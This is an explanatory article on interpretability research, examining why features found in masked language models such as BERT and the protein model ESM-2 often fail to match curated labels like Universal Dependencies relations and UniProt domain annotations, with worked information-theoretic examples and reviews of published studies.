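# Why features learned through masked language modelling may not match curated dataset labels

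## Background: masked tokens, learned features and curated labels

Masked language modelling trains a neural network on raw sequences of tokens. A token is the unit the network reads, which is a word or piece of a word in text and a single amino acid in a protein. A program hides some of the tokens in a sequence, the network predicts them from the tokens on both sides, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights to improve the predictions. The trained models contain a good deal of information about grammar or protein structure, although nobody supplied them with either.

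Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained networks, look for recurring patterns, called features, in the numbers a masked language model computes. They compare these features with categories that people have defined by hand, such as "adjective" or "zinc finger domain". Features often don't match these categories. A feature may respond to only part of what a label covers, to everything it covers and more, or to parts of what several labels cover. One reason is that the model is trained without the labels. Mismatches can also come from how the labels were developed and from the methods used to extract and score features.

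### Filling in hidden tokens

The standard example for text is BERT, a model from Google. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) illustrates its training with the sentence "my dog is hairy". A program picks 15% of token positions at random. Suppose it picks the fourth, "hairy". Eight times out of ten it replaces the word with a mask symbol, so the network receives "my dog is ___". One time in ten it puts in a random word instead ("my dog is apple"), and one time in ten it leaves "hairy" unchanged. In every case the network assigns a probability to each entry in a vocabulary of 30,000 words and word pieces. The loss, which training is meant to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to "hairy". A probability of 0.2 gives a loss of about 1.6, and a probability of 0.02 gives about 3.9. The training procedure calculates how each weight contributed to the loss and adjusts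 all the weights slightly to lower it.

If the program had hidden "dog", the network could have used "my" on one side and "is hairy" on the other. A left-to-right model, which predicts each word only from the words before it, would have had just "my". BERT's real inputs are much longer, at up to 512 tokens, and a full-length sequence gives it about 77 predictions to make. Devlin and colleagues trained it with a million weight updates on a corpus of 3.3 billion words.

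Because some of the words to be predicted are replaced with random words or left unchanged, the input does not identify every position that counts towards the loss. The network therefore has to keep a usable, context-dependent representation of every token, masked or not. This helps interpretability researchers, who mostly run the finished model on ordinary, unmasked text.

ESM-2, a family of models from Meta, applies the same method to proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and biologists write it as a string with one letter for each; a residue is one amino acid at one position in the chain. Insulin's sequence contains the fragment MALWMRLLPLLA. Fifteen per cent of twelve residues is about two, so the program might hide the fourth and the eighth and leave MAL_MRL_PLLA. The model then gives a probability to each amino acid at each gap, and the right answers are W (tryptophan) and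 L (leucine). Lin, Akin and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary-scale prediction of atomic-level protein structure with a language model*, write the loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i \in M} \log p(x_i \mid x_{\setminus M})$$

Here $M$ is the set of hidden positions, $x_i$ is the true amino acid at position $i$, and $x_{\setminus M}$ is the sequence without the hidden positions. The model is trained on about 65 million different protein sequences.

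ESM-2 comes in sizes from 8 million to 15 billion parameters (adjustable weights), which differ a lot in how well they predict amino acids. Lin and colleagues measure this by perplexity, which is roughly the number of amino acids the model's prediction is spread across at each position. Random guessing would score 20 and perfect prediction 1. The smallest model scores 10.45 and the largest 6.37. Several of the interpretability results on ESM-2 come from the smallest model, which takes little compute to analyse, so they describe a fairly weak predictor.

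This training uses no curated labels, because the correct answer at each gap is the original token. BERT has a second training task, predicting whether one stretch of text really followed another, but a program generates those labels by pairing a passage with its true successor half the time and with a random one the other half. BERT learns from human annotations only if someone later fine-tunes it, which means continuing the training on a labelled dataset. Lin and colleagues point out that ESM-2 is trained only on sequences, so any information about structure in the model must come from patterns in those sequences. Each model learns a distinction to the extent that it helps to fill gaps, whether or not annotators have a name for it.

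### What a curated label is

A curated label is a category that people assign under written guidelines, from a list fixed in advance. Part-of-speech tags are a simple example. In "my dog is hairy", most people would agree that "dog" is a noun and "hairy" is an adjective, but the tag for "is" is less obvious. The Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated corpus of English, tags it as a verb, while Universal Dependencies, a scheme meant to work across many languages, tags it as an auxiliary. Both tags are correct under their own guidelines, so a feature that exactly matched one scheme's labels would not match the other's.

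Protein labels take more work to produce. The main source is Swiss-Prot, the manually reviewed part of the UniProt protein database. In *UniProt*, Bateman, Martin and colleagues (2024) explain that an expert curator adds and evaluates the information in each record, some of which comes from experiments and some from computational prediction. Many of the labels apply to specific positions. For example, a curator might label residues 40 to 210 as a particular domain and residue 95 as a zinc-binding site. InterPro's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* define domains as distinct functional, structural or sequence units that can occur in a variety of biological contexts.

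PROSITE, a database of protein families and domains, maintains hand-written annotation rules for Swiss-Prot. Most of them depend on a profile, a statistical description of a domain's typical sequence. When a new protein matches the profile, the rule supplies the domain's name and boundaries, and often its active sites and disulfide bonds. The guidelines for writing these rules reserve some of them for supporting manual annotation, for instance when, according to PROSITE, the method behind a rule gives a significant number of false positives. A "manually curated" domain label may therefore come from a profile match rather than a biologist's residue-by-residue judgment. The label also applies equally to every residue between the two boundaries, including those that contribute little to the domain's function.

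Curated labels are also incomplete. According to DDBJ, the Japanese sequence archive, the January 2026 release of UniProt held 574,627 reviewed entries, which make up Swiss-Prot, and 202,556,314 unreviewed ones, so fewer than three in every thousand had been reviewed. Gaps within the reviewed entries probably do more harm to comparisons of features with labels, because researchers usually run those comparisons on reviewed entries. *eGenPub, a text mining system for extending computationally mapped bibliography* explains that curators select a representative set of papers about a protein rather than working through all of them, and concentrate on the most widely studied species. Bateman and colleagues report that about 17% of curated proteins have annotated metal-binding residues. A protein without this annotation may not bind metal, or it may bind metal without anyone having recorded it.

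Curated examples of short functional motifs are even scarcer. The specialist database for them contained only about 350 by 2025, according to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, because researchers have to find regions with a shared function experimentally and then align them. *On expert curation and scalability* describes literature-based expert curation as the gold standard for protein annotation. That seems fair for reliability, but curation is a much weaker standard for completeness.

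### Representations, neurons and sparse autoencoders

For every token in a sequence, each layer of a model computes a list of numbers called the token's representation at that layer. The smaller of the two original BERT models has 12 layers and 768 numbers per token, and the smallest ESM-2 model has 6 layers and 320 numbers per residue. These numbers depend on context. The leucines at the third and seventh positions of the insulin fragment enter the model as the same letter, but their representations differ because their surroundings do.

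Each of the 320 positions in a representation is a neuron. Most neurons don't stand for a single concept, such as zinc-binding, because neurons tend to be polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to a mixture of concepts (Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee, 2026, *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*). Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, compared the neurons of the smallest ESM-2 with Swiss-Prot labels and found that at most 46 neurons in any layer clearly aligned with a label.

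The usual explanation is superposition. A 320-dimensional space has only 320 directions at right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly so. If a model has thousands of concepts to represent, and most are absent from any given residue, it can give each concept its own direction with only a little interference. These directions don't line up with individual neurons, so each neuron responds slightly to many concepts.

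A sparse autoencoder is a second, separate network that tries to recover those directions. It takes a representation $x$ and rewrites it as a sum of a few features drawn from a large dictionary. For the smallest ESM-2, Setlur and colleagues used a dictionary of 10,240 features, 32 times the length of the representation. (How large to make it is the researcher's choice, and the choice affects how finely the features divide things up.) The network works in two steps:

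$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ex + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = D f(x) + b_D$$

The encoder $E$ turns the 320 numbers into 10,240 activations, and the ReLU function sets every negative activation to zero. The decoder $D$ holds one direction per feature. It multiplies each direction by that feature's activation and adds up the results to give $\hat{x}$, an approximation of the original representation; $b_E$ and $b_D$ are constant offsets. Training minimises

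$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. By itself it would be of little use, since 10,240 features can reproduce 320 numbers in endless ways, and most of these are no easier to interpret than the neurons were. The second term penalizes the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. If it is too low, dozens of features activate at every residue, and if it is too high, the reconstruction loses detail. In the autoencoders that Setlur and colleagues trained, a feature activates on roughly 1% of the residues in a protein.

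The autoencoder's loss doesn't use curated labels either. It rewards reconstructing the representation with few active features, and a feature can help do this even if it covers only half a domain, or two unrelated domains with a similar stretch of sequence. Mismatches between features and labels can therefore arise in the language model or in the autoencoder.

Researchers also isolate features without sparse autoencoders. In some studies of BERT, they cluster the representations and treat each cluster as a feature. In others, they examine which words a given attention head connects, attention heads being the components that pass information from token to token. Probing starts with a label instead. A researcher trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a chosen label from the representations. If the probe succeeds, the label is recoverable from the representations, but this doesn't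 show that any one feature of the model corresponds to it.

### Scoring a match

To compare a feature with a label, a researcher picks a threshold above which the feature is considered active, then counts tokens. Precision is the share of the feature's activations that fall inside the label. Recall is the share of the label's instances on which the feature activates. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only when both are. The counts below are invented examples for a test set of 10,000 residues, 1,000 of which carry a domain label.

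| Feature | Active, inside label | Active, outside label | Labelled but inactive | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close match | 900 | 100 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Finer than the label | 50 | 0 | 950 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Broader than the label | 950 | 2,850 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Cuts across labels | 300 | 700 | 700 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A feature that is finer than a label typically has high precision and low recall. In an extreme example from Simon and Zou, an ESM-2 feature activates on two positions in the tyrosine recombinase domain. It never activated outside that domain in their test set, so its precision was 1.0, but the domain is hundreds of residues long, so its recall was 0.011. A feature that is broader than a label typically has low precision and high recall. Some features in the same study activate on the beta barrels (sheets of protein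 rolled into a tube) of one family of receptors, but also on other beta barrels.

F1 does not show this difference and can be misleading. In the invented test set, a useless feature that is active on all 10,000 residues has a precision of 0.10 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.18. That is higher than the F1 of the finer feature, which was active only on labelled residues. Ranking features by F1 alone will therefore eliminate the precise ones first, at least when the label covers long stretches and each residue is counted separately.

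The signatures also don't always hold. Raising the activation threshold usually lowers a feature's recall and often raises its precision, so a researcher can make a feature look finer without changing the model. Gaps in the annotation can make a feature look broader than it is, because if it fires on a true instance of a domain that no curator has recorded, that instance counts as a false positive and lowers precision. Hunklinger and Ferruz (2025) point out in *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models for Sequence Design* that no ground-truth data exist on how a model reaches its decisions, and that an interpretation method may misrepresent this process even when the model has learned something biologically real. A precision of 0.25 may thus come from a model that groups things differently from the curators, from gaps in the database, or from a badly chosen threshold.

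## A worked example: which distinctions help to fill in a masked token

Anyone who knows how often each token occurs in each kind of context can calculate how much a distinction helps a model fill in masked tokens. A few invented examples are enough to produce features that are finer or broader than a label.

### How much a distinction is worth

Write $X$ for the masked token and $K$ for the context, meaning everything in the sequence that the model can see. The average loss over all masked tokens is

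$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 p(X \mid K)\right]$$

If we use base-2 logarithms instead of the natural logarithms we used for "hairy", the loss is in bits. The loss is 1 bit when the right token has a probability of one half, and 2 bits when it has a probability of one quarter.

Suppose that a model uses the context only to work out which curated label, $C$, applies at the gap. The best it can do is predict each token with the frequency that the token really has under that label. Its average loss is then $H(X \mid C)$, the entropy of the token given the label, and any other set of probabilities gives a higher loss. Now suppose that the model also works out which subtype, $S$, of the label applies. The lowest achievable loss becomes $H(X \mid C, S)$, and the difference is

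$$H(X \mid C) - H(X \mid C, S) = I(X; S \mid C)$$

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information between token and subtype. It measures how much knowing the subtype helps to predict the token once the label is known. It is never negative, and it is zero only when all the subtypes of a label have the same tokens with the same frequencies.

### Three invented cases

Take a label with two equally common subtypes, and suppose that the masked token is always G or A. (These are the letters for glycine and alanine, but all the numbers in these cases are made up for illustration.) In one subtype the token is G with probability 0.9, and in the other with probability 0.1. If a model merges the subtypes, G turns up half the time, so the best prediction is 0.5 for each letter and the average loss is 1 bit. If the model separates them, the loss is

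$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.469 \text{ bits}$$

The distinction saves 0.531 bits per masked token, which is large compared with the gap of about 0.71 bits between the smallest and largest ESM-2 models. A feature for one of the subtypes would be finer than the label. It would be active on half of the label's tokens and nowhere else, so its precision would be 1 and its recall 0.5.

The full saving is available only if the subtype can always be inferred from the context. If the context indicates the right subtype 80% of the time, the best prediction for the likelier letter drops from 0.9 to 0.74, and the saving shrinks to 0.173 bits. A subtype can also include tokens from more than one label. If G is likelier for half the tokens under each of two labels and A is likelier for the other half, the useful division puts half of each label's tokens in each group.

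If two different labels both predict G with probability 0.7 and A with probability 0.3, the loss is 0.881 bits whether or not the model separates them, even if the annotators had good reasons to distinguish them. Later training on the labels themselves would change this, because separating them would then lower the loss directly. If the labels are equally common, a single feature active on both would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1 against each. Its F1 would be 0.67, the same as for the subtype feature.

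Finally, suppose that the subtypes with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 do exist, but their label applies to only one token in 100,000. The saving is still 0.531 bits wherever the label applies, but averaged over all tokens it is about 0.0000053 bits. The model may never learn the distinction, because it can lower the loss more by using the same weights to improve its predictions of common tokens. But it could still learn a distinction this rare. BERT's corpus of 3.3 billion words would contain about 33,000 such tokens, and one pass through it would mask about 5,000 of them.

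### A grammar with known categories

Artificial text makes it possible to check this argument, because researchers know which categories produced it. They can generate sentences from a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rewriting rules with probabilities. One rule might turn a sentence into a noun phrase and a verb phrase, and further rules apply until every category at the bottom has turned into a word. For text of this kind, *Transparency at the Source* (2023) derives the probability of a masked word $w_i$ as

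$$P(w_i \mid w_{\setminus i}) = \sum_j P(w_i \mid N_j)\, P(N_j \mid w_{\setminus i})$$

where the $N_j$ are the categories that could stand directly above the gap. The other words in the sentence matter only through what they reveal about that category.

In *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (2023), Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues used a grammar of about 1,600 categories learned from the Penn Treebank. They proved that the Inside-Outside algorithm, a standard parsing procedure, reaches the lowest possible masked-prediction loss on text generated by such a grammar. The algorithm calculates how likely each category is to cover each stretch of a sentence. They then restricted the algorithm to the most frequent categories and measured its perplexity on 200 generated sentences.

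With every category available, the perplexity was 50.80. With 45 word-level categories and the 40 most common phrase-level ones, it rose to 54.09. Cutting the phrase-level categories to 20 raised it to 55.16, and cutting them to 10 raised it to 59.57. Removing the 1,500 or so rarest categories therefore raised the loss by about 0.09 bits per masked word, less than the 0.11 bits added by going from 20 phrase-level categories to 10. These figures are only a rough guide to how much each category helps, since the restricted algorithm doesn't necessarily make the best use of the categories it has left.

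Zhao and colleagues also trained versions of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on sentences from the grammar. These sentences have syntax but no meaning, so a probe can't rely on meaning. A linear probe on the 12-layer model recovered the sentences' tree structure with an F1 of 71.3, compared with 81.6 for the Inside-Outside algorithm and less than 41 for a probe on the model's input layer. Masked prediction can evidently lead a model to represent phrase structure when that helps to fill the gaps. The architecture also has to be adequate. A model with 3 attention heads per layer instead of 12 had a validation perplexity of 117.4 instead of 106.7, a difference of about 0.14 bits.

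### What the loss leaves open

A model may represent two labels separately even where they predict the same tokens, because the loss doesn't penalize keeping a distinction that doesn't improve predictions.

A distinction can help the model more than the improvement at a single gap suggests, because a representation also contributes to predictions at other positions. For example, two categories of word might contain the same words with the same frequencies, except that one usually comes before a noun and the other before a verb. Separating them doesn't help to fill a gap in that position, but it does help to predict the next word.

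The loss also doesn't determine which neuron or direction carries a piece of information. Suppose that a layer stores two facts as the numbers $u$ and $v$, where $u$ marks the subtype. Another model could store $u+v$ and $u-v$ instead. Its next layer can add the two and halve the result to get $u$ back, so both models can make identical predictions and have identical losses. In the first model a single neuron marks the subtype, and in the second no neuron does. More generally, if a layer produces $h$ and the next layer multiplies it by a matrix $W$, then for any invertible matrix $R$

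$$(W R^{-1})(R h) = W h$$

so replacing $h$ with $Rh$ makes no difference once the next layer compensates. Real networks have somewhat less freedom than this, because some of their operations, such as ReLU, act on each number separately.

This freedom also affects sparse autoencoders. $R$ might stretch one coordinate a hundredfold while the next layer shrinks it back. The language model's loss stays the same, but an error in that coordinate is a hundred times larger, so it adds 10,000 times as much to the autoencoder's squared reconstruction error. The autoencoder would probably use more features to represent that coordinate. Two equally good language models could therefore yield different features, which would match the same labels differently.

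Experiments also suggest that the loss does not fully determine the model. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) describes pairs of language models with the same architecture and the same pre-training loss, one of which did better on later tasks. The paper's explanation is that the training algorithm is more likely to reach some solutions than others with equal loss.

### Statistical and grammatical dependencies

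Nobody knows the true categories in real text, so researchers have to compare what helps prediction with what annotators have marked. They have good reason to expect some overlap. *Discovery of Linguistic Relations Using Lexical Attraction* gives an example sentence that takes 62.34 bits to encode when each word's probability depends on the word before it, but 49.85 bits when it depends on the word's grammatical partner.

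Filling in some gaps is close to predicting a label. In "I ___ this movie", choosing between "like" and "hate" amounts to classifying the reviewer's opinion. In *On the Inductive Bias of Masked Language Modeling*, Zhang and Hashimoto (2021) tested whether such gaps explain why masked training is useful. They continued BERT's training on three text-classification datasets under different masking rules, then fine-tuned it on the labels. Under one rule, they masked only words from a list associated with the labels, such as sentiment words for film reviews. Under another, they masked only words outside the list, and under a third, they masked words at random, as in ordinary training.

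Hiding the listed words gave the best accuracy. Accuracy with random masking was much closer to that of the runs that never hid a listed word than to the best result, and even those runs did better than BERT without the extra training. BERT had already completed its original training, so the experiment only approximates training from scratch, but it suggests that much of the benefit comes from predicting masked tokens that have little to do with the label.

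Zhang and Hashimoto propose that the model learns from these other gaps which words depend on one another. They measure the dependence between two words by their conditional mutual information given the rest of the sentence, the same quantity as in the argument above but with a second word in place of the subtype. They also prove that a model's error in estimating this quantity is at most its excess masked-prediction loss, the amount by which its loss exceeds the lowest possible. A model that fills gaps well therefore estimates these dependencies well.

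To see whether the dependencies match grammar, they calculated the dependency between every pair of words in a sentence and joined the words into the tree with the strongest links. The score is the percentage of hand-annotated grammatical links that the tree contains, ignoring each link's direction and the name of its relation.

| How the links are chosen | Sentences of up to 10 words | Longer sentences (24 words on average) |
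|---|---|---|
| BERT, averaged over possible words | 58.74 | 50.62 |
| Classic unsupervised parser | 55.91 | 48.76 |
| Joining adjacent words | 54.13 | 47.69 |
| BERT, actual words only | 52.44 | 44.75 |
| Mutual information without context | 33.94 | 28.05 |
| Random links | 28.50 | 9.14 |

BERT's best result is only 3 to 5 points above joining neighbours on average, but the gap varies widely between relations. BERT's dependencies recovered 59% of the links between verbs and their direct objects, against 30% for joining neighbours. We would expect this from the mutual-information argument, because knowing the verb greatly narrows down the possible objects. For links inside compound numbers, BERT's dependencies recovered 51% and joining neighbours 93%.

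They also did worse than neighbours on coordinating words such as "or". In one sentence, the annotation attaches "or" to "apathy", the first of the two words it joins, whereas BERT's dependencies attach it to "either". "Either" strongly predicts "or", so the mismatch reflects a real regularity that the annotation scheme treats differently. Zhang and Hashimoto attribute such disagreements partly to human convention. That is convincing for "either … or", but they give no comparable example for numbers.

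Hoover, Sordoni and colleagues (2021) came to a less favourable conclusion in *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence*. They used a measure based only on the words that actually occur, not an average over alternatives, and tested it on 1,700 sentences. BERT scored 46% to 47%, while joining neighbouring words scored 49%. This is consistent with Zhang and Hashimoto's results, where the actual-words version also scored below joining neighbours. Only 27% of the smaller BERT model's links between non-adjacent words were grammatical ones. Hoover and colleagues then repeated the calculation with parts of speech instead of words, in case details of vocabulary were obscuring the grammar, but the scores didn't improve overall. The dependencies that help prediction seem to overlap by about half with those that grammarians annotate, and much of that overlap consists of neighbouring words.

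The same approach works on proteins. Wang, Sharma and Li (2026), in *Neural Estimation of Pairwise Mutual Information in Masked Discrete Sequence Models*, trained a network to estimate the mutual information between all pairs of positions from a masked model's hidden states. They tested it on Sudoku puzzles and on protein sequences from a model called ESM-C, and report that the resulting maps recover known structural constraints. The network learned from the masked model's predictions, so the maps show dependencies in those predictions, which may differ from the dependencies in real proteins.

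Masked prediction also favours different information from methods that reconstruct their input. Principal component analysis (PCA) compresses data by keeping the directions that vary most. In a simplified linear model, Zhang and Hashimoto show that noise confined to single positions adds to PCA's error bound but not to that of masked prediction, because no other position helps to predict the noise. *The hidden advantage of mask resampling* (2026) similarly proves that a linear masked model can find a hidden direction where PCA fails, using a number of samples proportional to the dimension of the data. A sparse autoencoder is also a reconstruction method, so some of its features may track whatever varies most in a representation, even if the language model makes little use of it.

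### Training without word order

In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa from scratch on 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia after shuffling the words within each sentence. They fine-tuned it on ordinary text for a set of language-understanding tasks, and its accuracy was on average only 3.3 points below a model trained on unshuffled text. When they drew the words of the training text at random from the whole corpus, so that words from the same sentence no longer appeared together, accuracy fell by 18 points. Since English grammar depends heavily on word order, most of what these tasks require apparently comes from knowing which words occur together rather than from grammar learned by filling gaps.

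Word order still seems to help in filling gaps. Perplexity on a common validation set rose steadily as the shuffling broke up longer runs of words. Part of the rise may reflect the shuffled models' unfamiliarity with the validation text, but a more direct test also suggests that word order helps. Sinha and colleagues hid a verb and compared the probabilities of its singular and plural forms in sentences with another noun between subject and verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet ___ on the table". The ordinary model gave the correct form the higher probability 91% of the time and the shuffled one 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. The gap was smaller on a second test set (88% to 71%) and almost absent on a third, where results varied widely between training runs.

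A probe for grammatical links scored 80.4 on the ordinary model, 69.3 on the model trained on shuffled sentences, and 74.2 on the model trained on randomly drawn words, which had no sentences to learn grammar from. The probe is itself trained on annotated sentences, and it can predict many links from the words alone, since "the", for example, nearly always attaches to a noun. A good match between a representation and a grammatical label may therefore have little to do with what the model learned about grammar from masked prediction.

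The shuffled text retained some traces of the order that the researchers meant to remove. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, point out that the words were shuffled before the tokenizer split them into pieces. The pieces of a longer word therefore stayed together and in sequence, and the model could learn to use position from them. A simple classifier trained on the models' representations could tell which of two words came first in a normal sentence 81.5% of the time for the ordinary model, 66.0% for the shuffled one and 50.4% for a model with no position information. Ravishankar and colleagues also found a larger average gap, of 8.1 points, on a group of tasks that depend more on context and word order.

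Even so, the gaps on many tasks are small, and *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) offers an explanation. A language model can often recover a sentence's original order from its shuffled words. For example, "ate", "dog", "the", "bone" and "the" have only one sensible arrangement. Once the words are known, their order has little mutual information with the rest of the sentence's content.

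Finished models still rely heavily on word order. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) tested two multilingual masked models, mBERT and XLM-R, in five languages. Fully scrambling the context cut their accuracy at predicting masked words by 91% to 98% of its original value, and keeping function words such as "the" and "of" in place didn't prevent the drop. Fully scrambled sentences are unlike anything in the models' training data, so the drop probably overstates how much information order carries. But it shows that a model can depend on a distinction to fill in masked words even when another model, trained largely without that distinction, does nearly as well on labelled tasks.

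## BERT's attention heads compared with Universal Dependencies grammar

Many researchers who look for grammar inside BERT compare it with Universal Dependencies (UD). UD annotators link each word in a sentence to its parent, the word that governs it, and label the link with a relation. In "the dog chased a black cat", "dog" is the nominal subject of "chased", "cat" is its object, and "black" is an adjectival modifier of "cat". "Chased" is the root, so it has no parent. The UD page *Download UD treebanks* lists 339 treebanks (collections of annotated sentences) in 186 languages for the November 2025 release.

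The scheme makes some choices that other grammarians would make differently. It prioritises links between content words and, as *Meet UD_Czech-PDTC* (2026) explains, treats all function words as dependents. These include the copula, the "is" that joins a subject to its description. In "my dog is hairy", the root is therefore "hairy", and both "dog" and "is" attach to it. One advantage is that the rest of the tree stays the same in a language that leaves out "is".

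For each token it processes, an attention head gives every token in the sequence a weight, and these weights add up to 1. The head uses the weights to mix information from the sequence into the processed token's representation. The smaller BERT model has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. If a head processing "black" gives its largest weight to "cat", it has in effect linked the adjective to its noun. Some heads reliably make this link, although masked training does not require it.

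### Scoring heads against relations

In 2020, Limisiewicz, Rosa and Mareček (2020), in *Universal Dependencies According to BERT*, measured how closely such heads match UD's relations. For a relation $l$, a direction $d$ and a head with attention matrix $A$, they defined dependency accuracy as

$$\mathrm{DepAcc}(l,d,A) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(i,j)\in E} \mathbf{1}\left[A_{ij} = \max_k A_{ik}\right]$$

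Here $E$ is the set of word pairs that have relation $l$ in the annotation, with each pair ordered according to $d$, and $A_{ik}$ is the weight that the head gives word $k$ when it processes word $i$. The bracketed term is 1 if the largest of these weights is on the correct word, $j$, and 0 otherwise. For example, if a test set contains 200 adjective modifiers and the largest weight is on the correct noun for 180 of them, the head's accuracy from dependent to parent is 90%. Its accuracy from parent to dependent is the share of the same adjective-noun pairs in which the noun's largest weight is on the adjective.

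This is a form of recall. It counts only words that have the relation, so a head for adjectives loses nothing by also linking determiners to nouns. It also ignores how large the largest weight is, so a head that gives the right word a weight of 0.11 and several others 0.10 scores as well as one that gives the right word 0.99. *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025) points out that some heads concentrate on one word while others spread their attention widely.

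Word order alone can also produce a high score, because an English adjective usually comes just before its noun. Limisiewicz and colleagues therefore compared the heads with a positional baseline, which always predicts the most common relative position for each relation.

They also combined heads into ensembles. For each relation and direction, they ranked the heads by accuracy on 1,000 sentences and tried them from best to worst. They added a head if averaging its weights with those of the heads already chosen raised the accuracy. Once an ensemble had four heads, a new head could only replace an existing one. A parser had labelled these 1,000 sentences, but the final scores come from a separate UD treebank.

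| Relation and direction | Positional baseline (%) | Best single head (%) | Up to four heads (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner to noun | 56.5 | 95.2 | 97.2 |
| Adjective modifier to noun | 78.3 | 90.6 | 93.8 |
| Object to verb | 39.2 | 84.9 | 89.3 |
| Verb to nominal subject | 45.8 | 62.7 | 76.0 |
| Noun to its noun modifier | 25.4 | 41.5 | 54.7 |
| Average, non-clausal relations, both directions | 52.8 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
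| Average, clausal relations, both directions | 20.5 | 32.1 | 38.3 |

Clausal relations link whole clauses, as in "she stayed while I lit the fire", where "lit" depends on "stayed". They are rarer, and the linked words are usually further apart.

### From heads to trees

To build a complete tree, Limisiewicz and colleagues first averaged the heads in each non-clausal relation's ensembles, which gave one matrix per direction. They transposed one matrix to align it with the other, then combined the two, giving more weight to the more accurate direction. For every pair of words, they kept the largest value from any relation and that relation's name. They then supplied the correct root and used a standard algorithm to find the tree with the strongest links.

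The trees attached 52.0% of words to the right parent (the unlabelled attachment score), compared with 35.5% for a right-branching baseline, which links neighbouring words into a chain. The method scored only 37.4% with one head per relation and direction, so nearly all of its advantage over the baseline came from combining heads. Choosing the heads on 20 annotated sentences instead of 1,000 still gave 43.6%.

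Labelled attachment, which also requires the right relation, was only 21.7%, so about 58% of the correctly attached words had the wrong label. Some of these errors were unavoidable because the method never assigns clausal labels. But we would also expect many wrong labels if some heads find a word's parent without distinguishing what kind of dependent the word is.

### Heads that are finer or broader than a relation

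UD has a single label for adjective modifiers, but BERT has different heads for different distances. Head 9 in layer 3 links an adjective to its noun when they are at most two positions apart. Head 10 in layer 7 links them over longer distances, as in "a stable, green economy", where a comma and another adjective separate "stable" from "economy". Similarly, head 9 in layer 7 links objects to nearby verbs, and head 8 in layer 3 links them to more distant ones.

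These heads make finer distinctions than the UD labels. The subtypes in the worked example were useful because they predicted different tokens, but nothing suggests that near and distant adjectives do. The division more likely comes from how attention heads use position. Someone who found only the short-distance head might wrongly conclude that BERT misses distant adjectives. Limisiewicz and colleagues show the division in example sentences but do not measure accuracy separately at each distance, so it is unclear how sharp the division is.

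Other heads each cover several labels. In multilingual BERT, a version trained on text in 104 languages, the same heads appeared in the dependent-to-parent ensembles for adjective modifiers, auxiliaries and determiners. This was true of every language tested except Japanese, and the English model had such heads too. These heads link a word to the main word of its phrase, whatever the main word's part of speech. In "would facilitate" and "a green economy", such a head would link "would" to "facilitate", and both "a" and "green" to "economy". Objects and noun modifiers also shared at least one head in every language, but heads for subjects rarely served any other relation.

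Whether a head looks broad depends partly on the annotation scheme. UD treats "would" as a dependent of "facilitate", so the head's attention runs from dependent to parent for both auxiliaries and adjectives. In a scheme where the auxiliary governs the main verb, the same attention would run from parent to dependent for auxiliaries, and the head would seem to have two different functions.

Agreement with UD also varies between languages. In multilingual BERT, ensembles averaged 71.4% on non-clausal relations in languages that put the verb before the object, but 56.7% in Turkish, Korean and Japanese, which put the verb last. In Korean they scored 32.4%, below the positional baseline of 41.8%. Limisiewicz and colleagues suspect the model saw less text in these languages.

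### Rewriting the labels to suit BERT

Some differences between BERT's attention patterns and UD were systematic, so Limisiewicz and colleagues changed three of UD's conventions to match the patterns they had seen. In "cat is an animal", UD makes "animal" the root, but their version makes "is" the root and attaches the subject to it. In "there is a spoon", UD treats "there" as an expletive, a word that fills the subject's place without referring to anything, but their version treats it as the subject. In "apples, oranges and pears", UD attaches both "oranges" and "pears" to "apples", but their version attaches "pears" to "oranges".

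The head accuracies in the table above use the rewritten labels, while the tree scores use standard UD. An appendix to the paper gives the ensembles' accuracy on standard UD, so we can check how much the rewriting helped.

| Relation | Standard UD: baseline (%) | Standard UD: heads (%) | Rewritten UD: baseline (%) | Rewritten UD: heads (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb to nominal subject | 24.6 | 70.1 | 45.8 | 76.0 |
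| Verb to object | 39.2 | 80.7 | 39.2 | 78.5 |
| Non-clausal average | 49.1 | 73.4 | 52.8 | 74.1 |
| Clausal subject to parent | 23.3 | 58.6 | 20.0 | 24.1 |
| Clausal average | 24.7 | 41.0 | 20.5 | 38.3 |

Subject accuracy rose by 5.9 points, but the positional baseline rose by 21.2, so the heads' lead over the baseline shrank from 45.5 points to 30.2. In a sentence with a copula, the rewriting moves the subject's parent from a later noun or adjective to the verb, which is often the word right after the subject. The relation is then much easier to guess from position alone. BERT's attention agrees with the rewritten subject relations more often, but some of the extra agreement may come from heads that favour neighbouring words.

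Across all non-clausal relations, accuracy rose by only 0.7 points, while the baseline rose by 3.7. The paper states a baseline of 52.8%, but its twelve individual baselines average 51.6%, which would make the baseline's rise about 2.5 points. Results improved for auxiliaries and coordination but got slightly worse for objects.

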